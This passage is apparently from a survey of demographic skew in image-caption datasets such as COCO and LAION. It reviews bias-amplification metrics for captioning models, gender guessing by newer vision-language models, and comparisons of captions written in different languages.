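| Men / women | 47.4% / 23.7% | 63.6% / 35.1% |
| Gap | 23.7 points | 28.5 points |
| Men per woman | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lighter / darker skin | 61.0% / 8.1% | 79.7% / 15.7% |
| Gap | 52.9 points | 64.0 points |
| Lighter-skinned per darker-skinned person | 7.5 | 5.1 |

Gaps calculated over everyone pictured are misleading because over a quarter of the people in COCO have no gender label, compared with about 1% in Conceptual Captions. Counting unlabelled people lowers each group's share, which narrows the gap between groups. Among labelled people, the gender gap is 33 percentage points in COCO and 29 in Conceptual Captions, and the skin-tone gap is 77 points in COCO and 67 in Conceptual Captions.

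That doesn't prove that COCO is worse, since COCO's unlabelled people may differ from the labelled ones. The two collections would match on gender if 59% of the unlabelled people were men, rather than the 67% found among labelled people. They would match on skin tone if 27% of the unlabelled people had darker skin, a little over twice the labelled rate. So the comparison doesn't support the claim that web data are more skewed, and it weakly supports the opposite.

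Garcia and colleagues also found differences in what women and men were doing. Workers labelled 42.8% of women and 21% of men as posing, and 5.1% of women and 26.9% of men as playing sport. Including equal numbers of women and men would not remove these differences.

How often a group appears in the pictures also doesn't predict how well a model will do on images of that group. Garcia and colleagues had CLIP match the validation images to their captions. CLIP ranked the right caption in its top ten for 55.9% of images of adults, the most common age group, and 74.0% of images of babies and children. The rate was slightly higher for images of darker-skinned people (62.3%) than for those of lighter-skinned people (59.9%). CLIP was trained on a different collection, but adults are probably common there too.

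### Classifiers at web scale

LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, is too large to pay workers to label. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) drew about a million web addresses from its English and multilingual parts and could still download 464,161 of the images. They found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels and ran two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on all of them.

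FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the collection, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% male. Both labelled 50% to 60% of the faces White and most of them aged 20 to 39. The multilingual part was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part and had a larger male majority.

The paper gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which covers only the random choice of images. The classifiers' mistakes are a much larger source of error. FairFace has a published gender accuracy of 94% and DeepFace 97.4%. If those rates held on LAION's faces, the two would disagree on at most 8.6% of them, so their male shares would differ by at most 8.6 points. The shares differ by over nine points, so at least one classifier must be less accurate on these faces than on its own benchmark.

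Errors do the most damage to the counts of small groups. Suppose a classifier recognises a fraction *a* of a group's members and wrongly assigns a fraction *b* of everyone else to the group. If the group's true share is *p*, the measured share is

$$m = ap + b(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

If *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.03 and the true share is 2%, the classifier puts 4.4% of people in the group, and two thirds of them don't belong there. An auditor can correct the total with the second formula, but has to estimate *a* and *b* from a hand-labelled sample of the same collection.

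*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* covers nearly the whole dataset. A detector trained on COCO found the people, and the researchers dropped boxes under 30 pixels on a side because automatic gender labels didn't match human labels below that size. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of the people. Classifiers trained mainly on the cases where all three models agreed then labelled 199.9 million people, with "unclear" as an option.

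These classifiers matched 97.2% of held-out gender labels and 87.4% of held-out race or ethnicity labels, but the models had also agreed on most of the held-out images, so those images were probably easy. In a more informative test on 648 images, kappa for race or ethnicity was 0.638 between the classifier and a person and 0.654 between two people. The classifier agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but that still leaves a lot of disagreement about the categories themselves.

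About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women, or 1.2 men per woman. Race was unclear for over half. White people made up 28% of the total, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group, and more than 56% of those whose race was labeled, which is in line with LAION-5B. LAION-5B has between 1.3 and 1.6 men per woman when classified with FairFace, and over 2.3 with DeepFace. COCO's ratio of 2.0 is between these estimates, so whether the web looks better or worse than COCO on gender depends on the classifier.

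In images whose alt-text contained one of 63 crime words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level, and the share labelled Black was one and a half times its usual level. The share labelled White was 22% lower than usual.

### Should captions name race or gender?

To reduce bias, Zhao and colleagues suggest telling caption writers not to label gender or use racial descriptors. That would stop caption writers guessing, but many blind people want the information. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which blind and low-vision users asked for the gender, race and physical appearance of people on social networks. According to *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), users want people's identity and facial expressions in every setting studied, but hair colour only in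 some.

In *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and so might either use an image description or be the person described. According to Hanley and colleagues' summary, these users generally preferred concrete visual details to identity categories, except for photographs in which race, gender or disability is central to the meaning.

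Companies differ on whether their image-labelling systems should state a person's gender. Facebook started with 200 common concepts for its automatic descriptions and removed 103, including all gender terms. It kept "beard" and "jewelry", from which a listener may still guess the gender. It required about 80% confidence for ordinary concepts and up to 98% for sensitive ones. Google removed "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in 2020, saying that appearance doesn't reveal gender. Amazon's service was still predicting male or female in April 2021.

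The University of Colorado's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* advises writers who know the person pictured to use that person's own terms, and others to write "person", with details such as hair or clothing where they matter. COCO's writers were describing strangers, so visible details seem the best choice for such a collection. Writers should apply the same rule to everyone, because if they mention skin colour only when it is dark, a blind reader learns to assume that everybody else is white.

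### Labelling people who never agreed to it

The people in these photographs did not choose their labels, and most don't know they have any. Ethics boards approved the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Garcia and colleagues, but that is not consent from the people pictured. Labels can misgender people, and a choice between only male and female leaves out non-binary people. *Person-Centric Annotations* adds that later researchers may treat rough racial categories as facts, and that others could use such labels for surveillance or profiling.

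One argument for labeling people is that without labels nobody could have shown that darker-skinned women appear in 1.4% of the COCO images examined. That seems enough reason to count people, but a weaker reason to publish a label for each of them. The two LAION audits differ in how they release their labels. *Person-Centric Annotations* releases its gender and race labels, and the classifiers that produced them, only on request and under terms of use. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues supply a file that pairs each image's web address with the estimated race, gender, age and emotion of the faces in it.

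Keeping the labels private also prevents other researchers from checking or reusing them. *REVISE* could study skin tone in COCO only because Zhao and colleagues had shared their labels. For new collections, *Person-Centric Annotations* recommends asking people to describe themselves, which would resolve the concerns about both accuracy and consent. It is too late to do this for COCO, whose makers took the pictures from Flickr without contacting anyone in them.

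## Measuring whether captioning models repeat or amplify the skew

COCO's images show about two men for every woman, and the imbalance varies by object. Snowboards appear mostly with men, while umbrellas appear unusually often with women. A model trained on these images could repeat the skew, reduce it or make it worse. *Bias amplification* means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data.

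### Comparing shares object by object

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the score that later work builds on or argues with. (Their first author, Jieyu Zhao, is not the Zhao whose team labelled COCO's people in 2021.) They take the people pictured with an object *o* and calculate the share who belong to gender *g*:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{c(o,\text{man}) + c(o,\text{woman})}$$

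Here *c* is a count of images. An object leans towards whichever gender has more than half of its training images, written $g_o$ below. Amplification is the average rise in that gender's share between the training data and the model's output, over all the objects in the set *O*:

$$A = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} \left[\, b_{\text{model}}(o,g_o) - b_{\text{train}}(o,g_o) \,\right]$$

A calculation for two objects looks like this:

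| Object (all numbers invented) | Training images | Leaning | Model output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snowboard | 80 men, 20 women | men, 0.80 | 45 men, 5 women: 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Umbrella | 40 men, 60 women | women, 0.60 | 21 men, 29 women: 0.58 | −0.02 |

The score is (0.10 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.04, so the favoured gender's share rose by four percentage points on average, even though it fell by two points for the umbrella.

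Zhao and colleagues tested a COCO model that predicted the objects in a picture and the gender of the person, rather than writing captions. They took the true gender from the caption writers' use of "man" or "woman", and kept the 66 object categories that appeared with people often enough. In the training data, 86.6% of these objects leaned male, which is unsurprising given that men are much more common overall. The model strengthened the lean for 65.7% of the objects. The paper's text gives a mean amplification of 0.036 on the development images, but its results table gives 0.032 for those and 0.040 for the test images. Keyboards and computer mice already leaned male, and the lean grew by more than 0.10 for each.

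"Men Also Like Shopping" also reports a second experiment, on imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with activities and who is doing them. Across 212 verbs, amplification was 0.050 on the development images and 0.042 on the test images. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions. These cooking figures are the best known in the paper, but they come from imSitu rather than COCO.

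### Where the score goes wrong

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, went back to the same model's COCO predictions and found three faults in the score.

First, the score doesn't account for how common each gender is overall. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the score classes ovens as male. But men are 71% of the people in the data, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The model exaggerated this link between ovens and women, and men's share of the people it predicted with ovens fell by 0.10, which the score counts as a reduction in bias.

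Second, the measure doesn't show where an error started. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 0.70 to 0.83, either because the model predicted keyboards that weren't there in images of men or because it labeled keyboard users as men. Wang and Russakovsky checked both and found that the model predicted a keyboard in only 0.20% of images of men, below the true rate of 0.32%. The error came mainly from predicting gender, since the model predicted a man in 78% of images with a keyboard when the true share was 70%.

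Third, the score is very sensitive to the cut-off for predicting "man". The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of people, but 71.2% were men. Moving the cut-off until the predicted share of men matched the true share lowered amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which adjusts predictions until each object's gender ratio is close to the training data's, lowered it only to 0.021.

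So most of the headline result for COCO came from a general tendency to predict men. The 0.001 doesn't rule out other effects, though, because it comes from the same faulty score, in which opposite results for objects such as ovens and keyboards can cancel out.

Wang and Russakovsky replaced the score with two. One measures how much the objects in a picture distort the predicted gender, and the other how much the person's gender distorts the predicted objects. Both compare how often each gender and object appear together with the frequency expected from their overall shares. When they masked the people in the pictures, leaving the model only the surroundings, the effect of objects on predicted gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, while the effect of gender on predicted objects fell from 0.001 to −0.005.

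Any such score is limited by its list of objects, and COCO has no label for a dress, an apron or a beard. It also depends on which labels count as true. If those labels come from caption writers who guessed, a model that makes the same guess counts as correct.

### Why a captioner writes "man" for a snowboarder

A captioning model can exaggerate a skew in its training captions because it usually picks the most likely word. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of the training captions that give a snowboarder's gender use "man". The model will then write "man" for every new picture in which goggles and a helmet hide the snowboarder's gender, so the 90% skew in the data becomes 100% in the output even though the model learned the proportions correctly.

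Caption writers' guesses about gender add to the problem. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy called Equalizer, which adds two penalties to the usual one for predicting the wrong word.

The first applies to a copy of the picture, *I′*, in which a flat patch of average colour covers the person. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the penalty is the difference between the two probabilities:

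$$|\,p(\text{woman} \mid I') - p(\text{man} \mid I')\,|$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "man" and 0.1 to "woman" when the image shows only a slope and a snowboard, the penalty is 0.5. It is zero only when the two words are equally likely.

The second applies to the original picture, *I*. If the human caption says "woman", it is

$$\frac{p(\text{man} \mid I)}{p(\text{woman} \mid I) + \epsilon}$$

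where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the penalty is 0.4. Halving both gendered words and giving the rest to "person" leaves it at 0.4, so the model can still use a neutral word when it is unsure.

They fine-tuned an older captioner called Show and Tell with and without these penalties, on COCO images whose captions mentioned only men or only women. The share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 12.8% to 7.0%. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, it fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. The results for each gender are more revealing:

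| Caption | Women, ordinary | Women, Equalizer | Men, ordinary | Men, Equalizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right gender | 46.3% | 57.4% | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| Wrong gender | 34.1% | 13.0% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| No gender word | 19.6% | 29.6% | 20.7% | 36.4% |

The ordinary model got the gender wrong for a third of the women. Equalizer made fewer of these errors, partly because it used more neutral words. But even among captions of women that named a gender, the share that were wrong fell from 42% to 18%. For men, Equalizer named the right gender much less often than the ordinary model did.

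Equalizer's results also varied by subject in ways the averages don't show. It reduced the error rate from 30% to 18% on umbrella pictures and from 28% to 18% on kitchen pictures, but the rate rose from 7.3% to 8.1% on snowboard pictures, the example in the paper's title. When the person in the picture was masked, its captions still mentioned men twice as often as women.

Burns and colleagues also used two methods to test which part of the picture produced the gender word. One traces the word back through the network to the image regions that contributed most. The other blanks out one square at a time and records how far the word's probability drops. For each picture, they checked whether the most influential point lay on the person.

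| Method | Random point | Ordinary model | Equalizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing back through the network | 21.0% | 37.0% | 47.5% |
| Blanking out squares | 21.3% | 42.8% | 53.7% |

Equalizer relied on the person more, but in about half the pictures the strongest evidence for "man" or "woman" still lay somewhere else.

The paper has two versions, which report different error rates for the masking penalty used alone. In the conference version, *Overcoming Bias in Captioning Models* (2018), the penalty lowers the error rate only from 12.8% to 12.4%, while the revised version reports an error rate of 9.6%. Both versions report the same error rates for the full model, so the difference doesn't affect the main result.

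### Skew in the rest of the caption

Captions can get people's gender right and still be skewed. If captions usually described men on beds as "laying" and women on beds as "sitting", counting gender words and objects would miss the difference.

In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) selected equal numbers of real COCO captions about men and women for a bed, a frisbee and an umbrella. They then varied how strongly the verbs differed by gender, from a 30/20 split to a 45/5 split. Two scores based on word and label counts stayed at 0.50, meaning no bias, at every split. The score from a classifier that guessed gender from the whole caption, with the gender words hidden, rose from 0.64 to 0.89.

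*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) had already used a classifier to measure this kind of predictability, which it called "leakage". The classifier could guess a person's gender from COCO's correct object labels 67.7% of the time. Even a perfect object detector would leak that much, so amplification is the leakage a model adds beyond it.

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, adapted the method to captions. Their score, LIC, takes five steps:

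1. Replace words such as "woman" and "his" with a blank in both the human and the model captions.
2. Replace every word in the human captions that the model never uses with an "unknown" marker, because a richer vocabulary would otherwise give the human captions away more easily.
3. Train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's, with equal numbers of women and men.
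4. Score each classifier on new captions by adding up its confidence wherever it is right and dividing by the number of captions.
5. Subtract the human score from the model score.

A classifier with no clues is right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so unbiased captions score 0.25, or 25 on the paper's scale. Four of the nine models show the pattern:

| Model | Wrong gender | Model captions | Human captions | LIC |
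| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIC (Show and Tell) | 14.3% | 43.2 | 39.5 | 3.7 |
| Oscar | 1.4% | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 |
| NIC+ (NIC with extra training on images of men and women) | 12.9% | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7% | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 |

Oscar almost never got the gender wrong, but the other words in its captions revealed gender more than those in NIC's did. Equalizer reduced the number of wrong gender words but had the worst LIC of all nine models. Hirota and colleagues suggest that after Equalizer assigned a gender, it tended to add words associated with that gender, whether or not the picture supported them. The rise in LIC from 7.2 is fairly reliable, since LIC also rose by 3.2 and 5.5 points when Hirota and colleagues rebuilt the classifier on two versions of the language model BERT.

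The paper's claim that every model amplifies gender bias is less secure. With one of the BERT versions, NIC scored −0.8 and another model scored 0.3, both well within the variation between training runs. For skin tone, all nine models scored between 4.5 and 8.6, but the paper reports results from only one type of classifier.

A high LIC is also open to interpretation. Human captions score 39 rather than 25, and much of that gap must come from real differences between the pictures, such as who is playing baseball. A model that describes baseball more consistently than people do will produce captions that are easier to classify, even if none of them is false. Hirota and colleagues found that models with smaller vocabularies tended to score higher, although vocabulary size accounted for only about 15% of the variation among nine models.

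The same objection applies to their masking test. They hid both the person and the object most closely tied to gender, but left the setting visible, such as a kitchen or playing field. Oscar's captions still scored 39.0, about the same as the human captions. They attribute this to the language part of the model, but the visible setting could also explain it.

Nair and colleagues add that LIC does not distinguish between two directions of bias. If a model writes "a woman is holding a knife", it may have inferred "woman" from the knife or "knife" from the woman. Their own score, DBAC, measures the two separately. To measure the first, it hides the object words and tests how well a classifier can guess the objects from the remaining words, including the gender word. They had a model called BLIP describe COCO pictures as they covered more and more of the person. This part of DBAC rose from 10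 to 33, as it should if BLIP was guessing gender from the surroundings, while LIC fell from 11 to almost 0. Their claim that DBAC is the only reliable measure is too strong, because DBAC approximates the probability of a whole sentence by that of its object word, and LIC was never meant to detect gender guessed from the surroundings.

Equalizer improved the gender error rate but worsened the score for the rest of the caption, so an audit needs at least these two measures. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) reports both.

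### Five kinds of harm

None of these scores measures whether a skewed caption hurts anyone. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, a study from Microsoft and Princeton, started from the harms instead. They took five types from earlier work on image tagging. The examples here are illustrations:

- Denying people the opportunity to identify themselves: a caption calls a stranger "a man".
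- Reifying social groups, or treating the link between a look and a group as natural: long hair makes someone "a woman".
- Stereotyping: a caption gives a woman in an office a tray of coffee that isn't in the picture.
- Erasing: a caption turns a bride's sari into "a red dress".
- Demeaning: a caption calls grown women "girls".

These can conflict with the earlier measures. Burns and colleagues count a caption with the "right" gender as a success, but the caption may still impose an identity that the person would reject.

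Wang and colleagues look for where a harm arises by comparing human labels, the labels from the model's image network, human captions and the model's captions. If the image network labelled a person but the model's caption left them out, the image network did not cause the omission. They tried this on 17,360 COCO images with VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time.

Their search for possible stereotypes flagged 65% of VinVL's captions for at least one unsupported word. They present this as an upper limit, and it is a very loose one because the method counts "street" as suspiciously specific when the human label is "road".

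A narrower test checked whether VinVL mentions the same object equally often for different people, after accounting for the object's size and position. VinVL mentioned ties less often for women and dresses less often for men. Of the 500 most common objects, 23 showed a difference by gender and 20 by skin tone. At the 95% confidence level used, chance alone could produce up to 25 differences in each comparison if all 500 objects had enough examples to test. The lists are therefore useful for choosing pictures to inspect but are weak evidence of a general pattern.

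VinVL left out darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, but the margin of error was 1.6 points. It produced 27 captions with one of four known insults, such as calling women girls, while people wrote 178. COCO has five human captions per image, so the rates may be close. Wang and colleagues also point out that a test on COCO can't show how a model describes situations that COCO doesn't contain.

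### Newer vision-language models

The large gender errors of 2018 have mostly disappeared, at least for clear pictures. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) asked six models to describe 2,130 COCO photographs, half of women and half of men. The figures are the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, so a negative number means more mistakes about women.

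| Model | COCO captions | Choosing "his" or "her" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | −2.90 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | −27.54 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −1.45 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | +13.04 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −4.35 |
| Qwen3-VL | +0.19 | +2.90 |

The equivalent figure for the ordinary captioner in 2018 was about −30. The new test is easier because it includes only pictures of one person whose gender the caption writers and later annotators agreed on, but that is unlikely to explain a change of this size. A model could also score well by always writing "person", but Qwen-VL named a gender in about 96% of its captions when shown a few sample captions.

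The last column comes from a different test, in which the model is given a picture of a person at work and continues a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". MiniCPM-o and Phi-3.5-vision show little gender skew in their captions but are heavily skewed in opposite directions on this test. With 69 pictures of each gender, a gap of three percentage points amounts to two pictures, while a gap of 27 points amounts to 19. The older finding that a model can do well on one measure and badly on another still holds.

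Xiang and colleagues then put sample pictures and captions in the prompt to show the models what kind of answer was wanted. Eight samples showing only women changed MiniCPM-o's score on the pronoun test from −27.5 to +27.2. The effect on COCO captions was much smaller. Phi-3.5-vision scored −1.9 with only men in the samples and +2.1 with only women. Choosing the samples most similar to the new picture, from a COCO pool with twice as many men as women, gave about −2.3. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a caption fits its image, barely changed, so good quality scores are still not evidence of fairness.

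In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models on unclear pictures. They generated 60 pictures of faceless or hidden workers for each of 15 occupations. When asked what the person was doing, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 almost always gave gender-neutral descriptions, but LLaVA-v1.6 called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male.

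When the researchers told the models to guess, the answers changed sharply:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest of the four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |

Models therefore still guess gender when the image doesn't show it, but their guesses no longer simply follow the stereotype. A 2018 captioner tended to write "woman" for a person near an umbrella, whereas these models mostly default to "male" whatever the job. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal values for parts of the image with those for gendered words. For some jobs, such as babysitter, they found a female association in the middle of the network that faded by the output.

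These pictures came from an image generator, not from COCO. A human checker removed any with visible signs of gender, but the generator may have given its faceless figures a slightly male build, which would explain some of the guesses. Users asking for a description also wouldn't normally see a forced guess.

COCO itself has pictures suited to a more natural test. *BioPro* (2025) uses the 3,410 COCO images that annotators had marked as unclear in gender, alongside those with a clear label. It measures how often a model's captions contain gendered words in each group, and combines the two into one score for judging a correction:

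$$\text{CBR} = \sqrt{BR_n^2 + (BR_e - BR_e^{\text{base}})^2}$$

$BR_n$ is the rate at which the model names a gender on unclear images, which should be zero. $BR_e$ is the same rate on clear images, which should stay where it was before the correction. In an invented example, if a corrected model still names a gender in 30% of unclear images, and its rate on clear ones has dropped from 90% to 50%, the score is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A model that always writes "person" can't get a perfect score on this measure, though it could on a plain error rate.

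Less is known about whether modern captions are still skewed beyond their gender words, as Hirota and colleagues found for older models. Xiang and colleagues checked only the gender words. Nair and colleagues included LLaVA and Florence, but point out that neither model was trained on COCO's human captions, so a gap between their captions and COCO's isn't amplification.

The 2017 score has the same problem because it depends on the share of each gender in the training data, which is rarely available for current models. Substituting another population can give absurd results. For example, if we assumed that the training pictures of hairdressers matched the US workforce, which is 92% women, the models' guesses of 3% to 12% women would count as a huge reduction in bias.

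## Comparing captions written in different languages

Amplification scores compare a model's captions with human ones, and COCO's human captions are all in English. If the people who wrote them regularly omitted something that writers elsewhere would mention, a model that also omits it will look unbiased. An auditor can look for such gaps by asking people from other communities to describe the same photographs. Any difference in the captions must then come from the writers, their language, or the way researchers collected and processed the text.

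### Translated and newly written captions

Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022), in *Crossmodal-3600*, used Google's translation service to translate COCO's English captions into 34 other languages, and trained multilingual captioning models on the result, which they called COCO-35L. COCO-35L can't show what Thai or Turkish speakers would have written, because a translation contains only what the English writer mentioned. If all five English captions for an image describe a cat on a chair but leave out the owl embroidered on the cushion, the translations will leave it out too. A comparison of those languages would find almost perfect agreement, and the few differences would be translation errors.

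Translated captions are also poor references for testing models. Thapliyal and colleagues tested their best model against COCO captions, which were machine-translated for every language but English, and then against new captions by native or fluent speakers. Its CIDEr score fell from 0.98 to 0.58 in English and from 0.75 to 0.20 in Chinese. The second test also used different photographs, but they were the same for both languages. The steeper fall in Chinese suggests that the model had scored higher on the first test because its captions sounded like translations.

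Japanese has the best newly written set of captions for COCO. For *STAIR Captions* (Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi, 2017), about 2,100 part-time and crowd workers wrote five captions for each of COCO's 164,062 images without referring to the English ones. The public part has 616,435 captions for 123,287 images.

STAIR Captions also compares a captioner trained on its Japanese captions with one that wrote in English and had its output translated by Google Translate. The Japanese-trained model scored 0.833 on CIDEr, and the English model with translation scored 0.324. Part of that lead comes from the Japanese-trained model having learned the style of the STAIR captions, which were also the reference answers in the test. For one photograph, the English model wrote "A bunch of food that are on a table", which Google Translate turned into a "bundle" of food in Japanese, while the Japanese-trained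 model wrote that there were many doughnuts in a row.

The Chinese set is less independent. In *COCO-CN for Cross-Lingual Image Tagging, Captioning and Retrieval*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) collected 27,218 Chinese sentences for 20,342 COCO images, using software that suggested tags and sentences to each writer. These suggestions may have led writers to mention things they would otherwise have ignored. The set also has only about 1.3 sentences per image, so it provides little evidence of how much Chinese writers differ from one another.

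Crossmodal-3600 covers far more languages but doesn't use COCO's photographs. Thapliyal and colleagues chose 3,600 images from Open Images, aiming for 100 per language from places where people speak each of the 36 languages. The 100 images for Hindi come from anywhere in the world, because the researchers had already assigned the Indian ones to Bengali and Telugu. Paid annotators, all proficient in English, first rated English captions that a model had generated in COCO's style for a batch of 15 images. They then saw the images again without the captions and described each in their own language. Usually two annotators described each image in each language.

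The rating step was meant to teach everyone the same style without long instructions, and the batch was large enough to make the exact English wording hard to remember. Some writers clearly looked at the images afresh. A Spanish caption mentions the number 42 on a racing car and a Thai one mentions convertibles, details that the English captions leave out. But writers may still have remembered which objects the English captions named, so Crossmodal probably understates how much people's captions would differ if they hadn't read the English ones first.

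### The claim about East and West

The best-known prediction about such differences comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Takahiko Masuda, who hold that Westerners attend mainly to the central object in a scene, while East Asians attend more to its context. In their 2001 experiment, Japanese and American participants described animated underwater scenes, and the Japanese said more about the background and the relationships between things. *Culture and Attention*, a review by cultural psychologists, describes a substantial body of later work supporting this view.

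Attempts to replicate the wider theory have found little support for it. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017) repeated three well-known tests of attention to whole patterns or their parts, judgements of length, and noticing changes in a picture. They used much larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and found little evidence of consistent differences between American students and Asian students living in the United States. In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) gave simple perceptual tasks to 993 university students. According to the University of the Philippines' summary, *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026), they found no clear divide between East and West. The Filipino results closely resembled the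 Slovak ones.

Neither replication asked anyone to describe a scene. Hakim and colleagues' Asian participants had also moved to America, and Lacko and colleagues' 11 countries included Taiwan but not Japan, Korea or mainland China. An eye-tracking experiment by Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) suggests that having to describe a scene makes the difference. Canadian and Japanese students who simply watched underwater scenes looked at the same parts of them. When other students knew that they would have to describe the scenes, the Japanese looked longer at the background and talked about it more. So people may well describe pictures differently even if they don't ordinarily see them differently, and an audit of captions depends only on how people describe them.

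### Counting what a mixture of languages adds

Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, a paper published in its final form in 2025, used Crossmodal captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They measured content in four steps:

1. GPT-4 translated every caption into English, with instructions to keep all details.
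2. Another language model turned each caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. "A Siamese cat next to a pillow" has two objects, one attribute and one relation.
3. They merged the graphs of several captions, counting a thing once even if the writers used different words for it.
4. They compared the size of merged graphs from one language with that of graphs from three.

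The one-language graphs had 2.98 objects on average and the three-language graphs 4.35, which is 46.0% more. Relations rose by 66.1% and attributes by 66.8%. (The paper's text describes these as the gains from combining English with French and Chinese. Its results for that combination are actually 43%, 56% and 86%.)

These figures overstate the effect of language, because the mixed-language sets usually contain more captions and any extra caption tends to add something. The mixed sets pool three captions, while most one-language sets pool at most two, because Crossmodal has exactly two English captions for each image and rarely more than two in Russian, Chinese or Japanese.

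People who speak the same language also describe the same image differently. In one of the paper's examples, an American described a cat in an armchair. A second American also mentioned a pillow, and a Japanese participant mentioned the pillow and the owl embroidered on it. Adding the Japanese caption to the first English one raises the number of objects from two to four, but adding the second English caption instead would raise it to three. Only the mention of the owl could be attributed to language, and even that is uncertain because a third American might have mentioned it too.

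A fair comparison needs the same number of captions in each language. Ye and colleagues made such a comparison using captions from two models, LLaVA and Google's commercial Vertex service. They counted only objects that annotators had marked in Visual Genome, a densely labelled collection of COCO photographs. The supplement to their paper, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, adds a small comparison with human writers, 10 English speakers in the United States and 10 Japanese speakers in Japan, who captioned 30 images.

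| Captions in one language | Captions in several languages | Writer | Extra objects from mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three English | English, French, Chinese | Vertex | 23.9% |
| Three English | English, French, Chinese | LLaVA | 29.7% |
| Three French | English, French, Chinese | LLaVA | 4.5% |
| English with more English | English with Japanese | People | 8.4% |

The figure for human writers is the most relevant to COCO, and it is less than a fifth of the headline 46%. Relations rose by 7.7% and attributes by 6.5%. The supplement gives no margin of error, and with ten writers in each group, two or three unusually thorough Japanese participants could have produced these gains.

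The larger gains for models are partly due to how repetitive a single model's captions are in one language. Ye and colleagues found 4.63 objects per image when they pooled English captions from three different models, compared with 4.31 in Vertex's English, French and Chinese captions. Using different models therefore added at least as much as using different languages.

They also measured expression, or how a caption is worded. For each set, they took the difference between the highest and lowest scores on scales such as emotional tone and how concrete the nouns are. Mixing languages widened the range of tone by 53.4% but the range of concreteness by only about 2%. Adding a caption can never shrink a range, so the results for tone have the same problem as the object counts.

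Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a translated caption's original language. It was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. They conclude that translation left no detectable traces of the original language, but the result also means that the classifier found almost no difference in what the captions were about.

They then fine-tuned GIT, a captioning model, on the human captions from one language at a time, all translated into English. For six of the seven languages (all but Chinese), the version trained on that language best matched new captions from it. This is better evidence of a difference, but the training and test captions came from the same pool of annotators, so GIT may have learned the habits of a few people.

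The captions don't fit the theory about East and West very well either. It predicts that Americans will describe the main object's attributes and Japanese people will describe the relations between objects. In Crossmodal, the Japanese and English sets had almost the same number of relations per object (0.58 and 0.59). The Japanese sets had more attributes per object than the English sets (0.72 and 0.49), which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

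### Measuring which things people mention

Total counts don't show what one group mentions and another leaves out. Berger and Ponti (2025), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, therefore measured *saliency*, the share of an image's captions in a given language that mention a given kind of thing:

$$\text{saliency}(l, o, i) = \frac{1}{n_l} \sum_{j=1}^{n_l} f(o, c_j^l)$$

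Here $n_l$ is the number of captions of image *i* in language *l*, and *f* is 1 if caption $c_j^l$ mentions the entity *o* and 0 if it doesn't. The entities come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, so a mention of a dancer also counts as a mention of a person.

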